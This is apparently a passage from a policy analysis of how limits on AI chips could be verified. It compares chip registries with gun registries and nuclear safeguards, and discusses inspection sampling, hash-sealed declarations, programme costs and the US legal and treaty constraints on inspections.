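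At the same rate, inspectors would make about 11,000 visits a year to 100,000 small chip sites. They would reach about 68 of the 625 forbidden groups and so almost certainly find some. But if they found violations as often as ATF does, about 5,000 visits would turn up some problem, and only about one in 70 of those problems would be part of the forbidden project. The average group would wait nine years for a visit, far longer than a training run takes.

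### How chips differ from guns

A chip registry would have a much better starting point than a gun registry, because it can record chips at the factory instead of starting with the guns people already have at home. Only a handful of plants make advanced AI chips, whereas the United States alone has 21,367 licensed gun manufacturers and 1,678 importers. Owners also typically replace AI chips after a few years, while guns remain useful for decades.

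People and organisations with only a few chips should also be easier to track than gun owners. A group of 16 H100s usually belongs to an organisation with accounts and a business address. Software can read a chip's identifier, which should produce fewer errors than asking people to copy a number from a rifle. A connected chip can also help prove its location.

One unregistered gun is enough for a murder, but training a leading AI model takes many chips. If a chip registry achieved 90 per cent compliance in a stock of 22 million H100-equivalents, 2.2 million would be unregistered. These might do little harm if thousands of unconnected owners held them, but a single organisation that controlled them all could carry out many forbidden training runs at once. The compliance rate, the usual measure of success for a firearms register, would therefore be a poor measure of whether a chip limit was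 working.

In other respects, chips are harder to regulate. Someone has to hold a gun to fire it, so police can at least start with the registered owner. A chip's user can be in another country, and the registered holder may not know what a customer is computing.

Police also come across guns far more often than chips. ATF received 654,879 requests to trace guns in fiscal 2025, many from officers investigating crimes, and each request can expose a false or missing record. A chip used in a forbidden training run stays in its rack and looks the same as before. Few checks of a chip registry would happen by chance like this, so officials would have to arrange more of them.

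## What each method must know, what it exposes and what it costs

Officials who arrange checks need information that holders may prefer to keep private. Under a registry, every holder continually reports a little information. Inspections require much more, but only from a few holders and on a single day. If inspectors check 229 chips in a stock of a million, most owners never have to let them in, but those owners must still have reported their chips for the sample to cover them.

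| Method | What officials need first | What they need while it runs | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Identity, holder and location of every item | A report of every sale, move and loss from every holder | Customers, military capacity, possible targets |
| Periodic inspection | The list for that site | Entry, and a test that tells a genuine item from a substitute | Designs, model weights, site security |
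| Challenge inspection | A suspicion and an address | The same entry and test, at short notice | The same, plus hints of how the accuser found out |
| Chips sent in for checking | Serial numbers and owners | Delivery before a deadline, and the same test | The chip and any data left on it |

Checking that a chip is not a substitute carries little risk, because an inspector can read its electronic identifier without learning anything about the owner's business. Checking a nuclear warhead is much riskier, since measurements precise enough to prove it is real may also reveal how it works.

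### What outsiders could learn

A complete chip registry would be worth stealing. Nvidia's competitors could learn who its customers were and how much each had bought. An AI company could guess from a large delivery that a rival was preparing a large training run. A foreign army could work out how much computing capacity another country's defence ministry had and where it was located.

States worry most about disclosing locations. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes this problem in talks with North Korea. Under earlier American plans, North Korea would have declared at the start where all its nuclear weapons were and which facilities had made, tested and stored them. If the talks then collapsed, the United States would keep what amounted to a target list.

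This conflict has limited what treaties cover. Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, notes that American and Russian treaties have counted missiles and bombers, which are relatively easy to observe, but have never tracked individual warheads. The United States estimates that Russia also has 1,000 to 2,000 shorter-range warheads, which have stayed largely outside verification.

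Inspectors who enter a data centre see its entrances, guards and cameras, which would all interest a saboteur. The greatest danger is theft of the model weights, because anyone who copies those files has the finished model without paying to train it. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could also slow innovation and concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it. If a verification device can also be used to punish, for instance by disabling chips, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

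In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) propose that chips record only a few critical facts, such as snapshots of the weights or whether a training run has passed a limit, but not the training data. But the weights are part of what the company wants to protect. Shavit's design is safer in this respect because inspectors collect only a fingerprint of each snapshot, while the operator keeps the snapshot itself.

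### Limited access and neutral places

One remedy is managed access, in which the two sides agree beforehand how far inspectors may look. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to enter instead of seeing them all. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way.

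A data centre would need different rules, since inspectors can't identify a chip electronically if the computers are off. The operator could let inspectors choose racks from a floor plan, escort them past covered equipment, and let them take away only a list of serial numbers.

Any restriction on inspectors' access also gives a cheat a way to hide violations. Suppose the firm with 1,000 chips is allowed to keep inspectors out of one room that holds 100 of them. If it has sold 50 chips, it can claim they are in that room, and inspectors could read the other 900 serial numbers without finding any missing. The firm loses this advantage if inspectors choose which room stays closed.

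Shavit suggests taking the chips out of the building instead. AI chips usually sit in servers that technicians can easily remove, so the owner could take out the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral inspection site. Inspectors there could check each chip as they would during a visit without learning anything about the building, but they would miss any unregistered chips still in it.

An owner might also fear that somebody had tampered with the chip while it was away. Fist and Grunewald's plan includes a stock of 100 replacement chips to reduce disruption, and a worried owner could keep the replacement.

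### Declarations that stay sealed

Neither remedy protects the list itself, but a holder can do so with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters called its fingerprint. Anyone who has the text can compute the fingerprint, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from the fingerprint or find two texts with the same one. A holder can therefore hand over fingerprints of its declaration while keeping the declaration secret, then reveal individual entries later.

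Suppose that the firm has secretly sold 50 of its 1,000 chips. It writes one line for each chip $i$, with the serial number and address, adds a long random number $r_i$, and gives the regulator

$$h_i = \text{hash}(\text{serial number}_i,\ \text{address}_i,\ r_i)$$

The regulator now has 1,000 fingerprints and can't read any of the lines. It draws number 417. The firm must send line 417 with its random number, and the regulator recomputes the fingerprint. If the result matches, the firm hasn't changed the line since the declaration, and an inspector goes to the address to look for the chip. After 45 draws, the regulator has a 90 per cent chance of having picked at least one missing chip, and it has read 45 lines instead of 1,000.

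Serial numbers and addresses follow patterns, so without the random numbers the regulator could compute fingerprints for every likely combination until one matched.

Philippe and colleagues apply the idea to North Korea. They lay a grid of 151,200 points over the country, about a mile apart, and give each point an entry, although they expect only 100 to 200 sites. They hash the entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until a single fingerprint represents the whole declaration. North Korean diplomats could bring it to the talks on a piece of paper. To open one entry, North Korea would supply its contents and 18 other fingerprints, which reveal nothing about the other sites.

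The empty entries let the United States test whether North Korea's declaration is complete. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would name the grid point and North Korea would open that entry. If the entry listed a site, inspectors would visit it later as planned. If the entry was empty, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection there. North Korea would therefore have to decide what to declare before it knew which places the United States suspected.

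Under the plan, North Korea would also promise not to move weapons between sites, and satellites would monitor for movements. Chips change hands more often and satellites can't track them, so holders would have to submit new fingerprints after every move. A regulator that can't read the entries also can't spot a serial number that two firms have registered, or compare a seller's report with the buyer's. The seller and buyer could partly solve this by agreeing on one random number for each sale, so that matching reports produce matching fingerprints.

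Perry proposes a more elaborate system for warheads, in which each new sealed entry is linked to the warhead's previous one. Every update comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the update obeys the treaty's rules without revealing its contents. A country could use these proofs to show that a warhead had not gone to a forbidden location. The system combines an American and a Russian hash function and remains secure as long as either function does, so neither country has to trust the other's. The research team showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023.

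Perry overstates the method by presenting it as verification without intrusive physical inspections, because the proofs concern only the entries in each country's own inventory database. Perry argues that these databases are accurate because losing track of a warhead is dangerous and foreign intelligence could expose false records. That is a good reason to expect few mistakes, but a government that wanted to hide ten warheads could leave them out of the database from the start, and every proof would still be valid.

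### What the programmes cost

Fist and Grunewald's 2023 working paper for CNAS includes a budget for having owners send in randomly chosen chips. For $n$ checks a year, the annual cost in millions of dollars is

$$9.9 + 0.12 + 0.8 + 0.0002\,n$$

The first figure covers 33 staff at 300,000 dollars each, including overheads, with three in a central office and one in each of 30 trade offices. The second covers cameras and scanners, and the third covers the replacement chips, both spread over five years. Each check costs another 200 dollars for postage and handling and takes less than ten minutes of an inspector's time.

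The total is 10.9 million dollars at 500 checks a year and 11.8 million at 5,000. The staff could handle up to 30,000 checks, but by the same arithmetic the total would then be 16.8 million, well above the 10 to 12 million that Fist and Grunewald give for the full programme. Their figure of roughly 11 million therefore covers the capacity to make 30,000 checks, but not the postage and handling for most of them.

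Growth in the number of chips has little effect on the total cost. For the implied world stock of 22 million H100-equivalents, two rounds of 5,100 checks each year would cost about 13 million dollars.

Nuclear inspections cost more than ten times as much. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates 171.4 million euros to nuclear verification for 2026, including 150.1 million for carrying out safeguards. It lists another 51 million euros of verification work and equipment that the regular budget doesn't cover.

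Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports more than 3,000 verification activities in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The magazine reported a year earlier that inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023. Combined with the 2021 count of 280 inspectors, these figures suggest that an average inspector spends about 50 days a year at nuclear sites and that each activity costs around 50,000 euros, although the figures come from different years. Much of that money pays for work away from the site, such as analysing samples and evaluating states' reports.

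A chip check is much simpler than a nuclear inspection, so some of the difference is real. But the cheap estimate also leaves out several things a working programme would need:

- **The registry.** The budget has no separate line for building or running it, though Canada's firearms register showed how far the cost of such a system can overrun.
- **Follow-up.** If 3 per cent of serial numbers are wrong, as in the Canadian sample, 5,000 checks will produce about 150 false alarms a year. Somebody has to investigate each one, and visit the site if the owner's explanation is poor.
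- **The owners' costs.** Technicians have to remove the chip and reinstall it. In some of the newest systems several chips share one liquid-cooled board, so an owner can't post a single chip.
- **Forbidden use.** The inspectors would confirm only that the chip exists and is in the right hands. Shavit's 232 inspectors, who would also read the chips' logs, would cost about 70 million dollars a year at 300,000 dollars each, before anyone paid for computers to test the training records.

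Fist and Grunewald wanted Congress to give the Bureau of Industry and Security about 57 million dollars more a year, including about 45 million to modernise its enforcement, partly through better use of trade and licensing data. The 57 million is a better guide to the cost of acting on the results.

An inspectorate also depends on its members paying what they promise. IAEA members held the 2026 budget at the previous year's level, without the 3.8 per cent adjustment for rising prices. G-77 and China (2026), a group of developing countries, report that the draft for 2027 does the same. Members owed the agency 124.2 million euros, nearly a third of their regular contributions for 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*. The European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the agency could cover its operations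 only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not paid.

### Reporting and entry under American law

The United States government can usually require a business to report what it sells. Export rules already give it a legal basis for collecting data on chips that go abroad, but it needs another for chips that stay in the country. The executive order of October 2023 based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, and that duty ended when the next president revoked the order. A lasting domestic registry would probably need a new law.

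The Constitution's protection against self-incrimination is one limit on what a registry can make people declare. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't punish a man for having an unregistered sawn-off shotgun, because registering it would have meant confessing to a crime. Congress then barred prosecutors from using a registration as evidence of an earlier or simultaneous offence, and the court upheld the revised law in 1971. A person ordered to declare smuggled chips could raise the same objection. But companies, which own most AI chips, don't have this protection.

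The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses, so officials normally need a warrant if an owner refuses entry. But in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace safety inspections, the Supreme Court held that officials can get a warrant without evidence of a violation at that address, provided they chose the business under a neutral plan. Choosing sites at random from a chip registry should qualify as a neutral plan.

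In 1972, the US Supreme Court allowed inspections of gun dealers' premises without a warrant because anyone who enters such a closely regulated trade knows that inspectors will come. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the court said it had put only four trades in this category: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard. It refused to add hotels. Data centres have no comparable history of regulation, so a chip regulator should expect to need warrants.

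A challenge inspection would be harder to authorise than a routine one. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required officials to get a criminal search warrant for any challenge inspection the owner resisted, while an administrative warrant is enough for a routine inspection. A criminal warrant requires probable cause, meaning good reason to believe the search will find evidence of a crime. A tip from a foreign intelligence agency might not persuade a judge, especially if the agency refused to reveal its source.

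The courts have also not settled how far the government can make a manufacturer help it read a device. Bernabei and colleagues recall that in 2016 the FBI demanded Apple's help in opening a suspected terrorist's iPhone, but a private contractor opened it before a court could decide. A law that expressly required AI chips to keep logs would put the government in a stronger position than the FBI was in. Bernabei and colleagues still expect some companies to resist, though they note that the largest AI developers have been willing to share security information.

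### Consent between states

An international inspectorate has only the rights that each state has granted it, and it can't ask a judge for a warrant against a government. Those rights differ between states. For example, some states with little nuclear material still have an older form of agreement, which the IAEA says significantly affects its ability to reach sound yearly conclusions about them.

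A state may also have to consent again in practice to inspections it has already accepted in law. Iran had a safeguards agreement in force when IAEA inspectors wanted to return in 2025, but the agency first had to negotiate procedures in Cairo. According to the IAEA (2026), the procedures took Iran's concerns into account and were in line with the existing agreement.

A country that exports chips can require buyers to consent to inspection as a condition of sale. American officials have no right to enter a data centre in Malaysia, but they can refuse further chips to an owner who doesn't send in a chip they ask to inspect. This threat doesn't work against a country that makes its own chips, so a global limit would need a treaty.

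Negotiating an inspection agreement could take years. Bernabei and colleagues count 11 years from the first American proposals for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, to the IAEA's statute coming into force. They also cite a complaint by France's AI Commission that the American executive order of 2023 helped reinforce American dominance by slowing AI development elsewhere. This objection came from an ally, even though the order sent no inspectors abroad.
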